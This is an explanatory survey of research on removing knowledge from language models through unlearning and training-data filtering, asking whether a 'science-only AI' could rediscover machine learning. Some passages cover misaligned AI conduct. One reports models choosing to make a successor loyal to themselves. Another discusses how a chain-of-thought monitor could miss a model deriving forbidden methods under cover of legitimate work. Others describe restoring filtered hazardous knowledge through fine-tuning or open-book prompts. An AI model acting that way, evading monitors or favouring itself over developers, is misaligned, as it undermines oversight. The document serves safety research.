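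Since 2024, many searches have used a language model to make the changes. According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), this began with FunSearch, in which a language model rewrites short pieces of code and a score determines which versions survive. The system in *The Little Scientist* also diagnoses each failed attempt and bases the next one on the diagnosis. *MadEvolve* (2026), which applies the approach to cosmology, describes language models as "intelligent mutation operators". *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports that Google DeepMind has used another such system, AlphaEvolve, to find learning algorithms for games with hidden information. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026), Lu, Lu and colleagues automated the whole process, from research idea to written paper.

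These systems waste far fewer attempts than AutoML-Zero did, largely because their language models were trained on text about gradient descent, momentum and most other things worth trying. That makes them more useful for research, but they can't show whether an AI could rediscover these methods without having seen them. AutoML-Zero started without this knowledge, but its mutations were random. Testing what a science-only AI could do would require a language model with its mathematics and general reasoning intact but its knowledge of the target algorithm removed.

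## Language models asked to reinvent algorithms they were made to forget

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, ran a test close to this one. They chose 20 classic computer science algorithms, used unlearning to remove one at a time from small language models, and then gave each model a programming problem that calls for the missing algorithm. They used unlearning because training new models on text that never mentions the algorithm, though cleaner, would have taken far too much computing.

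The experiments used three models. Two were 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3: Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, and Instruct, which doesn't. The third was Gemma-4, with 12 billion parameters. Each combination of model and algorithm needed its own round of unlearning, which produced 60 altered models.

### Removing one algorithm

For each algorithm, the team prepared 40 to 60 questions, such as what Dijkstra's algorithm is, or how to find the shortest path through a network. The model answered each question 16 times, and another language model judged the answers. An answer received a reward of 1 if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then made the rewarded kind of answer more likely. To preserve the model's other knowledge, the team also trained it on its own original answers to about 20,000 other prompts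 in mathematics and coding.

At first nearly every answer earned a reward of 0, which left nothing to reinforce. The team therefore replaced the algorithm's name with a random string, recorded how the model responded to a term it had never seen, and then put the real name back. About 3,000 such examples taught the model to treat the name as unfamiliar. During unlearning, the team also started each answer with "Okay, I remember it:" so that the model couldn't earn the reward just by learning to open with a refusal.

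On roughly 50 new questions per algorithm, Qwen3 Thinking revealed nothing about the target in 96 percent of its answers on average. The average was 94 percent for Instruct and 90 percent for Gemma-4.

### Twenty problems and three levels of help

Each problem requires a Python program and specifies how fast it must run. A model could run code and had up to 20 rounds to get a solution accepted. After a failed submission, a verifier (the same model with a different prompt) generated an explanation of the error without giving the answer. Zhao and colleagues set time limits that slower, better-known methods would exceed, and manually reviewed the accepted programs.

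Each model had 128 trials per algorithm at each of three hint levels: no hint, a general hint about the approach, and step-by-step instructions in plain language. The table shows the percentage of the 20 algorithms that each model got right at least once.

| | Qwen3 Thinking | Qwen3 Instruct | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning, no hint | 95 | 85 | 100 |
| After unlearning, no hint | 50 | 30 | 55 |
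| After unlearning, general hint | 65 | 45 | 70 |
| After unlearning, step-by-step hint | 100 | 80 | 100 |

Individual trials succeeded much less often than these figures suggest. Without hints, unlearning cut the average success rate from 81 to 30 percent for Thinking, from 38 to 7 percent for Instruct, and from 80 to 35 percent for Gemma-4.

Without a hint, nine of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model. A general hint, usually a sentence or two, reduced that number to four, although one of the five additional recoveries was a single success in 128 trials. With step-by-step instructions, every problem was solved by at least one model. A data filter could easily miss a hint as short as the general ones.

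### Dijkstra and Strassen

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route from one point in a network to every other point. It repeatedly picks the unfinished point nearest the start and checks whether going through that point shortens any other route. In the task's example, roads run from point 1 to points 2 (length 10) and 3 (length 5), from 3 to 2 (length 2) and 5 (length 9), from 2 to 4 (length 1), and from 5 to 4 (length 4).

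| Nearest unfinished point | Distance from point 1 | Distances that improve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | point 2 to 10, point 3 to 5 |
| 3 | 5 | point 2 to 7, point 5 to 14 |
| 2 | 7 | point 4 to 8 |
| 4 | 8 | none |
| 5 | 14 | none |

Without a hint, Thinking recovered Dijkstra's algorithm in 55.5 percent of trials, Instruct in 8.6 percent and Gemma-4 in 88.3 percent. In one of Thinking's successful trials, its early program treated every road as length 1. It then submitted Bellman–Ford, a slower method that it still knew, and the verifier explained why that took too long. In the fourth round it proposed scanning all the remaining points for the one with the smallest distance, which is Dijkstra's rule. In a failed trial, the same model kept resubmitting Bellman–Ford and finally suggested that the stated time limit might be a mistake. It had considered taking the points in order of distance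 but rejected the idea because "that's for Prim's algorithm". Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the points, is so similar to Dijkstra's that the model already had most of the answer.

Strassen's algorithm multiplies two 2×2 matrices using seven multiplications of numbers, while the usual method uses eight.

| Product | Calculation | Value |
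|---|---|---|
| M1 | (1 + 4) × (5 + 8) | 65 |
| M2 | (3 + 4) × 5 | 35 |
| M3 | 1 × (6 − 8) | −2 |
| M4 | 4 × (7 − 5) | 8 |
| M5 | (1 + 2) × 8 | 24 |
| M6 | (3 − 1) × (5 + 6) | 22 |
| M7 | (2 − 4) × (7 + 8) | −30 |

The top-left entry of the answer is M1 + M4 − M5 + M7 = 19, which matches the usual calculation, 1 × 5 + 2 × 7. The other three entries are M3 + M5 = 22, M2 + M4 = 43 and M1 − M2 + M3 + M6 = 50. The entries can also be tables, so a program can repeat the method each time it halves them. The time then grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81, instead of 3.

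No model recovered Strassen's algorithm without a hint, or with the general hint to split the tables into quarters and use fewer than eight multiplications. With the step-by-step hint, Thinking succeeded 25 percent of the time and Gemma-4 succeeded 88.3 percent of the time, but that hint lists all seven products, so the model only has to turn them into code.

The Strassen result is less informative than it looks. Neither Qwen model had solved the problem without hints before unlearning, so only Gemma-4's drop from 60.9 percent to zero, and not the Qwen models' zeros, is evidence about forgetting. On the other hand, the problem included more information than a real inventor would have had, since the required running time of n to the power log₂ 7 makes it nearly obvious that seven multiplications are enough.

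Someone can derive Dijkstra's rule by asking which distances can no longer improve. Strassen's seven products for multiplying matrices depend on an algebraic coincidence that no such question leads to. Backpropagation looks more like Dijkstra's algorithm, since it follows from the chain rule.

### Difficulty, names and feedback

Zhao and colleagues compared their results with difficulty ratings from Luogu, a website for practising competitive programming. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms in the easier group without hints, and no model recovered any of the 6 in the harder group. (The other two had no rating.)

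The Moore vote, which finds the item that fills more than half of a list, is the exception among the easy algorithms. It keeps one candidate and a counter, raises the counter when the next item matches, lowers it when it doesn't, and takes a new candidate whenever the counter reaches zero. The program is only a few lines long, but it is hard to think of. Gemma-4 submitted a program that instead picks 64 items in a scrambled order and counts how often each one appears. This passed the automatic tests, but the researchers rejected it because some lists would defeat it. That was correct under the rules of their experiment, but a system trying to get something done could use a substitute that nearly always works, so a failure to recover the original algorithm is weaker protection than it seems.

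In a separate experiment, the team left the weights unchanged but prevented the models from writing the algorithm's name while solving the problem. They used four models, adding Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters and a Gemma-4 with 31 billion. Average success rates fell by 19 to 39 percent, even though the models still had all their knowledge. The success rate of Gemma-4 with 12 billion parameters on Strassen's algorithm fell from 60.9 to 0.8 percent. The two larger models lost only about a fifth of their overall success and still solved Strassen's problem in 37.5 and 43.8 percent of trials.

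The blocking was somewhat crude. For Dijkstra's algorithm, it barred Qwen3 Thinking from 42 tokens, including the single letters D and V, and it lowered scores on unrelated mathematics problems by an average of 6 points across the models. Some of the decline therefore reflected a general loss of performance. Still, a name seems to help a small model retrieve what it has learned, so filtering out only vocabulary might hinder weak models more than one would expect, and strong ones less.

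The verifier raised the success rate but did not help recover any new algorithms. Qwen3 Thinking succeeded in 20.5 percent of trials without feedback, 30.1 percent with its own feedback and 36.6 percent with feedback from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but it recovered half of the algorithms in all three cases. Without feedback, its answers became shorter from round to round, and it sometimes gave up or blamed the testing software, which Zhao and colleagues call "thought collapse". Fresh attempts helped more than long revision. Across 128 trials, each algorithm that Thinking solved at all was solved in the first round of at least one trial.

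### How much the recovery rates overstate or understate

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on what a model could reinvent, because unlearning left some knowledge behind. There is good evidence for this. Dijkstra's algorithm was the least forgotten target in all three models, and in Qwen3 Thinking only 72 percent of test answers did not reveal it, compared with 100 percent for Strassen's. Part of the difference in recovery between the two algorithms may therefore be due to retained knowledge. Qwen3 Thinking's output just before its successful submission also included the remark that the required speed would follow "if we don't use a heap". Textbook versions of Dijkstra's algorithm use a heap, a structure for quickly finding the smallest item, so the remark may reflect retained knowledge of one of those versions.

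But the rate could also be too low, because the unlearning penalized models for rederiving an algorithm as well as for recalling it. The judge's instructions for Dijkstra's algorithm gave 0 to any answer that correctly described the central mechanism, even if the model presented it as a fresh derivation. Some training questions asked how to find shortest paths but named no algorithm, and a model that worked out the answer from scratch lost its reward. This training might teach a model to avoid the idea wherever it comes up. The researchers point out that hints restored much of the performance, which shows that the models could still write the programs, but not that they were still as willing or able to think of them.

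Unlearning also did some general harm. Gemma-4's average score on a 2025 mathematics competition fell from 82 to 68 percent, and to 46 percent in the version that had lost the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, a method used in data compression. A few results improved, such as Gemma-4's success rate on the Dijkstra problem, which rose from 52 to 88 percent. Each combination had only one unlearning run, so it is unclear how much of these changes is due to chance.

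The size of the models matters more than any of these defects. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters are far weaker than the best systems of 2026, and a science-only AI would be useful only if it were strong. It could also make many more than 128 attempts. It would therefore be rash to assume from the zeros that larger models, or models given more attempts, would also fail.

The experiment also leaves out part of what someone rebuilding machine learning would have to do. In every task, the model is told that a method exists and how fast it should be, much as AutoML-Zero's setup supplied the goal of learning from examples. All 20 target algorithms solve problems about networks, text and numbers that have a definite right answer. None is a learning method, which can only be judged by trying it on data.

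### Inferring a fact that no document states

A model can also regain withheld knowledge by combining clues from its training text, without any deliberate attempt at invention. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by training models on documents that each held a small piece of evidence. In one experiment, the documents gave only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. After training, a model could identify the unnamed city as Paris without working through the distances in writing, though no document had identified it.

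The ability was unreliable. It varied widely from run to run and with the wording of the question, especially when the hidden pattern was complicated. *Connecting the Dots* concluded that models of the time were unlikely to manage it in settings that matter for safety, which would need much more complex inferences. It also noted that ordinary training text could make the task harder because most documents are irrelevant, or easier because the text is so varied.

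Later work found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites research by Betley and colleagues in which models described behaviour they had been trained to show, without having seen it described. The paper itself studies the reverse, in which a model uses facts stated in earlier training to explain examples it meets later.

These experiments concern facts and simple rules, which are more like training recipes than assembled methods. Suppose a filter removed every paper on scaling laws but missed a dozen papers in soil science and banking that each mention a model's size and how much text it was trained on. The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter is an easier pattern to infer than the location of Paris, so Drexler's warning about inference applies with some force. Judging the filter would require knowing what the remaining documents imply together, which nobody can check by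 reading them one at a time.

### Models trained only on old text

Historical language models need no unlearning, because their training text ends before the discovery in question. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, the largest such model they knew of in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. They ask whether such a model could arrive at later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers or a 1935 helicopter patent. They also ask, as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has, whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

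The announcement reports no rediscovery of this kind. Its closest result is from a test of Python, a programming language created decades after the cutoff. The researchers showed historical models some example functions and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. Every correct solution was either a single line or a small change to an example. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Results improved slowly with model size and remained far below those of models trained on the web.

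We can infer little from this about whether strong reasoners could rebuild machine learning, because talkie is weak in general. Its training used about a twenty-fifth as much computing as Gopher's. Scanning errors in its training text also weakened it. In controlled tests, models trained on uncorrected scans of old text learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark on representing the past, the chat version of talkie scored 22.6, while the current model Kimi K3 scored 94.4.

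A cutoff date is also hard to enforce, because old books acquire modern introductions and libraries record wrong dates. Despite a filter for anachronisms, talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War. Levine and colleagues also used current Claude models to judge and polish its conversation, which lets in some modern influence. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks that uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It measures the probability the model assigns to a description of each event and tests whether the model can answer a question about it. A correct answer about an event after 1913 suggests a leak, but the check can't show whether the model learned about an earlier event from a modern account.

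Some builders add training aimed at discovery. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, was trained first on 22 billion tokens of text written before 1900, then on physics texts, and finally with reinforcement learning on problems about contradictions. If the people choosing the contradictions know how physics turned out, the training works partly as a hint.

A developer would presumably learn little about a science-only AI by telling an ordinary model to act as if it lacked machine learning knowledge, although this would take much less compute than making a real one. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that asking a modern model to imitate period writing doesn't produce convincing historical text. Even when a model was given extra training on period writing, readers could still tell its passages from authentic ones. The paper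 concluded that only a model trained from the start on period text is guaranteed to avoid anachronism.

### A direct test with backpropagation

In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) proposed the general design that Zhao and colleagues later put into practice. The proposal was to remove a result from a model along with its "forget-closure", meaning every paraphrase, supporting lemma and chain of reasoning that leads to it, and then ask the model to derive the result from permitted axioms and tools. A proof checker or hidden tests would check the answer. Yang suggested starting with a moderately difficult theorem and with KMP, a fast method for finding a word in a text. KMP was among the 20 algorithms that Zhao and colleagues tested. No model recovered it without a hint, but Qwen3 Thinking recovered it in 15.6 percent of trials when given a general hint.

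Backpropagation is not among Yang's suggested pilots or the 20 algorithms, so neither work answers the question directly, but the same design would suit it well. A task could supply a layered formula with 1,000 adjustable numbers and require the slope of the error with respect to each, using at most ten times the computation of one evaluation. Nudging the numbers one at a time would exceed that limit because it takes 1,001 evaluations, and forward-mode differentiation would exceed it too. Nudging would still work for checking the answers, where speed wouldn't matter. A general hint might be to start from the error and work backwards, and a step-by-step hint would give the recurrence for the sensitivities.

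Deciding what belongs in the forget-closure is difficult. Under Yang's definition, it would include the adjoint method, the reverse mode of automatic differentiation and Le Cun's derivation with multipliers. But a science-only AI would keep the adjoint method for weather forecasting and design work. A realistic test should therefore let the model keep it, and a capable model would probably pass easily. A test that removed it would instead measure how much a model can work out from calculus alone.

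Another version of the experiment could give a model only the layered formula and some data and ask for a good fit, to test whether it tries to compute the slopes without being told to. The experiment would also need control models that had unlearned an unrelated algorithm, to separate the effects of missing knowledge from those of general damage. A historical model trained only on text from before 1960 would be a better subject than any unlearned model, because that text would predate Kelley's and Bryson's papers and almost everything that followed from them. But it would have to be much better at mathematics than talkie.

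In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues recast landmark discoveries as puzzles without the vocabulary of their fields and gave them to models trained in the ordinary way. Rewording a problem does not remove a model's knowledge of the solution, so a model that solves such a puzzle may have reasoned its way to the answer or simply recognized it.

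## Removing one field of knowledge from a model while keeping the field next to it

The reinvention experiments removed one algorithm at a time. A science-only AI would have to lack a whole field, and none of the earlier cases provides a rule for where that field ends. Developers may not need one. People can sort spam from ordinary mail even if they can't define spam, and a program can learn the difference from the messages they have sorted. Developers could similarly label passages as machine learning or something else, train a classifier on the labels, and delete the passages it flags as machine learning from a model's training text.

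The closest test of this idea used medicine and biology. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained language models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They tried to remove medicine (the forget domain) while keeping everything else, including biology (the retain domain). They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because models this small contain too little knowledge about weapons for anyone to measure a decline.

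### Sorting words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford based the boundary between their forget and retain domains mostly on the topics in three medical tests. They put symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and neurology in the forget domain, and kept psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and non-medical genetics in the retain domain. The labels only had to be fairly consistent for the experiment, though a doctor would find it odd to separate neurology from psychiatry.

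Most earlier filters kept or dropped whole documents, but Rathi and Radford labelled individual tokens. One of their sample pages is about growing vegetables in water and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. A document filter has to keep those mentions or drop the whole page, whereas a token filter can remove just the few words about disease.

The labelling started from an existing language model, Google's Gemma 2, because nobody could label billions of tokens by hand. A sparse autoencoder split the model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. Claude models described the features and picked out the medical ones, and 600 of these remained after a quality check. A token was labelled medical if it activated at least two of the 600 very strongly, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. Repeating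 the second rule extended the label from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter".

This procedure would have taken too much computing to run on the full training text, so they used it to label 8.2 million tokens and trained a much smaller classifier on those. The classifier uses the text before and after each token, because only the surrounding words show whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computer security.

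They then filtered the medical tokens in two ways. With *loss masking*, the model still reads the tokens but does not learn to predict them. *Removal* masks the loss too, but also replaces the tokens with a blank marker so the model never sees them.

Sorting by whole documents separates medical text from other text poorly. The document classifier flagged 18 percent of the pages, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical. In a collection of 100 pages with 1,000 tokens each, removing the flagged pages would discard about 9,000 non-medical tokens. It would also leave medical tokens on many of the remaining pages, since about 77 percent of all pages contained some.

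A model can learn some of a field from small remnants left in its training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in those pages.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford measured how much medicine a filtered model had missed by finding its loss on medical articles, then comparing it with an unfiltered model trained to the same loss. The slowdown is the number of training operations used for the filtered model divided by the number needed for the unfiltered one. For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering.

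These ratios can be converted into the size of an unfiltered model that predicts medical text equally well. At 20 tokens per parameter and six operations per parameter per token, the largest model took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations to train. One 7,000th of that would train an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters, and one 30th would train one of about 330 million. After token removal, a model with 1.8 billion parameters therefore predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million. Because the smaller model is below the size range of the paper's main series, the exact ratio is less certain than the large gap between the two methods.

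The 7,000-fold figure also makes the change in loss sound larger than it is, because loss falls slowly as computing increases. If ten times as much computing lowered the loss by a tenth, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss only about 1.5 times as high. The figure does not mean that a filtered model would need 7,000 times as much training to learn medicine later.

The filtered models did, however, score around chance on medical questions from Indian entrance exams and the American licensing exam. Token filtering also made answers to everyday health questions about ten times less correct, as judged by a Claude model. One filtered model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism, a form of food poisoning.

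Rathi and Radford describe no noticeable decline in biology, the field the model was meant to keep, although their more detailed results show that token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and did not affect other subjects. In a separate comparison, they varied how much text each filter removed. When both filters lowered performance in medicine by the same amount, token filtering consistently lowered performance in biology less than document filtering did.

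The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering the training data of large models. But the largest model tested was very small by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

They also tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping some at random. If the classifier started out accurate, even a few more errors made the filter much less effective. Developers with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text. A larger model can then relearn most of the retain domain from what is left, but it gets somewhat worse at everything. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents, instead of individual tokens, were only slightly worse at sorting tokens.

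So labelled examples were enough to draw a usable boundary between medicine and biology. The filtered models could still recognize the subject removed from their training data. After training to decline health questions, the model filtered by token removal declined them about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without declining ordinary requests more often. A science-only AI could presumably be trained to decline machine learning work in the same way.

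### Biothreats, fine-tuning and an open book

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a cruder filter on larger models. The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing biology documents that could be relevant to biological weapons. The filter relied on a list of about 6,000 telltale terms, according to a summary, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work. The strict version dropped every document containing at least two of the terms, or 8.42 percent of the main training text. A milder version did the same for most of the training, but in the last stage it used a classifier that restored about half of the flagged documents.

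The milder filter brought scores on the biothreat test close to chance with no notable loss elsewhere. The strict one lowered those scores a little further and slightly reduced general knowledge. The team was surprised that removing roughly a tenth of the data, much of it harmless, did so little damage, and concluded that removing too little is the more common danger. This suggests that developers could also discard many borderline passages about machine learning. But the benchmarks covered broad knowledge and common sense, so a model could do well on them even after losing a specialized skill such as 4D-Var.

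O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models, which means training them further, on papers from the removed field. This training ran for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still did worse than the unfiltered one. The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal response to a chosen topic. The effect of circuit breaking wore off quickly with further training, even on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biothreats.

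Three hundred million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 training steps could run many more. They expect good documents to be harder to get, since the test questions and papers they used cost more than $200,000 to assemble. Good documents on machine learning would be easy to get, because anyone can download textbooks and lecture notes.

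The filter also gave little protection when the missing facts were in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them. Circuit breaking helped here, but no combination of defences worked when the model was both fine-tuned and given the abstracts.

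This is a serious limitation for a science-only AI, which would need to read new papers to be of much use. Any paper that explained how to train a network would supply the missing knowledge, as in the open-book test. Its developers would therefore have to filter its library and search results as well as its training text.

Anthropic's experiment had a weaker effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing gives 25. The margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, so the filter removed a third of the measurable knowledge. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not decline significantly.

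When the filter in this experiment was too aggressive, it mainly damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the forget domain. A similar filter for machine learning would risk damaging knowledge of statistics and numerical optimization, the closest subjects and the ones a science-only AI needs most. Adding a second classifier to the filter slightly raised the model's harmful knowledge, even though that classifier had done best at sorting artificial test documents. The researchers suspected that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

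### What the remaining knowledge implies

Critics of unlearning object that nearly every capability has good and bad uses. A programmer who writes secure code must understand how attackers break in, and a chemist who can make medicines knows much of what it takes to make poisons. These critics conclude that unlearning suits isolated facts, such as someone's private data, much better than it suits capabilities.

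They add that a model can infer removed knowledge from what remains. Suppose facts A and B together imply C, and a developer wants to remove C. The developer can also remove A or B, but that removes more knowledge than intended. Weakening the model's ability to draw conclusions would ruin it for other work. Training it not to draw this particular conclusion is likely to have only a superficial effect, because networks tend to learn simple rules and an exception for one inference isn't simple.

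Backpropagation fits this pattern closely because it follows from the adjoint method and the fact that a network is a series of computing steps. Removing the adjoint method would make the model worse at weather forecasting and engineering design. The fact about networks is hardly more than a definition, and a model that couldn't derive backpropagation from the two would be poor at science.

The medicine experiment doesn't answer this objection, because most clinical medicine doesn't follow from biology. Doctors have to learn the right dose of a new drug from trials, because they can't work it out from a cell biology textbook. Medicine is therefore more like training recipes, which also record the results of experiments, than like assembled methods. O'Brien and colleagues similarly expect filtering to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of documents, but not for broad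 tendencies such as toxic language. By that condition, filtering is more likely to work for the best ratio of tokens to parameters than for the chain rule.

Narrow models are also difficult to make because a skill may depend on simpler skills that a model learns from much broader text, and developers can't always tell in advance which ones. If a model learns part of its statistics from machine learning tutorials, removing the tutorials may weaken its statistics. Rathi and Radford's aggressive filters made models worse at everything, which is consistent with this, but training on less text could also explain it.

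Removing a skill after training is difficult for a different reason, which is that a network doesn't keep its skills in separate compartments. This is one reason Rathi and Radford filtered the data before training. They also mention gradient routing, which is meant to create compartments during training by letting text on a chosen topic change only certain parameters, so that developers can delete them later. Gradient routing may tolerate imperfect labels, which would help with machine learning, but a model could still derive a deleted machine learning technique again.

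### Roger's case for removal

Fabien Roger accepts that present methods are poor but still thinks removal is worth pursuing. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, he describes a test he devised with Aghyad Deeb. They take unrelated facts, apply an unlearning method to all of them, and then reteach the model some of them. If the information is gone, relearning some facts should not help with the others. On three of their four sets of facts, no method came close to halving the model's accuracy on the facts it had not been retaught. After they corrected an error in the data, unlearning did work on the fourth set, invented birthdays that they had taught the model by fine-tuning. They caution that such artificial facts can make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

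This test would suit training recipes, because telling a model the best learning rate for one network reveals little about how many layers another should have. It would work badly for assembled methods, which aren't independent of each other. A model that relearns gradient descent might then work out correct answers to questions about backpropagation, and the test couldn't distinguish this from knowledge that had remained in the weights.

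Roger answers the rebuilding objection by arguing that removal can help even when a model could rediscover what it lost. Current models do much of their difficult thinking in writing, so if a model has to work out a forbidden method before using it, someone monitoring its written reasoning may notice. Rathi and Radford make the same point about advanced models that must reason at length about a filtered subject. Roger doesn't expect this to restrain a radically superintelligent system.

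The reply works for subjects in which the derivation itself looks suspicious, such as a model reasoning its way towards a nerve agent. But a model that derives the adjoint of a layered simulation may be doing what a meteorologist asked for, so the monitor would have to judge what the result was going to be used for. Monitoring would work better for training recipes, because a model without them has to run a series of training experiments to find them, and these are harder to mistake for work in another field.

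Roger also considers teaching a model false facts so that it can't tell which of its beliefs about a subject are true, but the simplest version failed in his tests. O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar by adding misleading biology documents to the last stage of training, and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The idea looks even less promising for machine learning, because a model can test a false rule for computing a gradient by changing an input slightly and measuring how the output changes, but would need a laboratory to test a false claim about a virus.

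### Attempts to filter out AI research

No published experiment appears to have removed machine learning from a model's training text and measured what the model could still do. The nearest experiment, in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), removed discussion of AI to find out whether models behave worse after reading many stories and articles about AI systems that misbehave. Its blocklist covered general discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of intelligent machines, and it flagged 9.30 percent of the main training text.

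The 6.9-billion-parameter models had to choose between an acceptable and a misaligned action in each scenario. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers or to the AI itself. On the main set of questions, the model trained on unfiltered data picked the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, and the model trained on filtered data 31 percent. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems, without any filtering, reduced the rate to 9 percent.

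These results concern what a model tends to do, while a science-only AI depends on what the model can do. Tice and colleagues deliberately kept basic knowledge about AI in the filtered text. Their experiment shows that developers can remove a large body of writing about AI and still train a working model, but it does not show how well such a model could design a successor.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic suggest filtering out AI research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive or sabotage. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to material on how developers test and monitor models. Both proposals cover only a small part of AI research, and neither would remove a paper on optimizers.

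### Five passages to label

A researcher could begin the missing experiment with a working definition, as Rathi and Radford did. The forget domain might be text that helps a reader design, train or improve a system that learns from data. The retain domain would be all other science, including general tools and findings that scientists made with the help of a trained network. Five invented but typical passages show how well this definition would work.

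| Passage | Label for the whole document | What a token filter would probably hide |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical-analysis chapter on conjugate gradients | keep | a remark that the method can also train networks |
| Data-assimilation paper with a correction network | disputable | the network's layers and training settings |
| Chemistry paper on neural-network potentials | disputable | the network's design and how the chemists trained it |
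| Tutorial on training networks | remove | nearly everything except the calculus |
| Scaling-law paper | remove | model sizes, token counts and fitted constants |

Conjugate gradients is a method for solving large sets of linear equations, Ax = b, by finding the x that minimizes ½xᵀAx − bᵀx. The spring from the first section is a case with one unknown. Apart from a constant, its loss is (5/2)w² − 10w, so A is 5 and b is 10. Starting from w = 0, the method computes the remaining error, b − Aw = 10, and the best step size in that direction, 10²/(10 × 5 × 10) = 0.2. It then moves w to 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is the exact answer. The method has therefore trained a linear neuron in one step. Few labellers would remove the chapter for that reason, because engineers who simulate stresses or heat flow would lose a basic tool.

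The data-assimilation paper is harder to label. A labeller who knows the subject might flag the adjoint equations because they are backpropagation, but removing them would also remove 4D-Var. A labeller who goes by vocabulary would keep them, since the paper calls the loss a "cost function" and the parameters a "control vector". A classifier trained on the second labeller's labels would learn to flag the section on the correction network and leave the mathematics alone. The model would then lose a scientific method for correcting forecasts but keep the method for training the network.

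In the chemistry paper, the disputed part is harder to cut out. A neural-network potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms, which lets chemists simulate molecules far faster than by solving the equations of quantum mechanics at every time step. The force on each atom is minus the slope of the energy with respect to the atom's position, so the software has to differentiate the network to get the forces, usually in reverse mode. If the filter hides that calculation, readers can't see where the forces come from. If the filter leaves it in, readers learn how to send derivatives backward through a network, and the only step missing for training is taking the slopes with respect to the weights as well.

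A developer could remove all such papers and let the AI run finished potentials as black boxes. The AI could then simulate molecules, but it would be considerably less useful to a chemist because it couldn't build a potential for a new material or find out why an existing one gives bad results.

The training tutorial is easy to label as machine learning, and removing it would cause a moderate loss of neighboring knowledge. It would also have taught the AI to hold back test data and to notice when a model fits noise, but statistics textbooks cover both. A token filter would probably keep the tutorial's explanation of the chain rule, which a general calculus text would also provide.

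Removing the scaling-law paper does the least harm to science. The only part that might be worth keeping is its explanation of how to fit a power law to noisy measurements, which an ecologist or an astronomer could use. Token filtering works best on this paper because it can hide the scaling-law constants while keeping the statistics.

Disagreements over passages like the second and third would do more harm than the random errors that Rathi and Radford studied. Random errors remove an equation from one paper but leave it in another. A labelling policy that allows the adjoint method keeps it in every meteorology paper, so the model can learn it thoroughly. A policy that excludes the method removes it everywhere, so the model can't learn it from other documents.

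The usual measurements might not reveal the problem. A model that had never read a machine learning paper would be bad at predicting the next words of one, so the slowdown calculated from its loss could be enormous. It would probably also fail an exam full of unfamiliar terms. Those results are reasonable signs of ignorance in medicine, but a better test for machine learning would be an open-ended task that provides data to fit and names no method, like the one suggested earlier for backpropagation.
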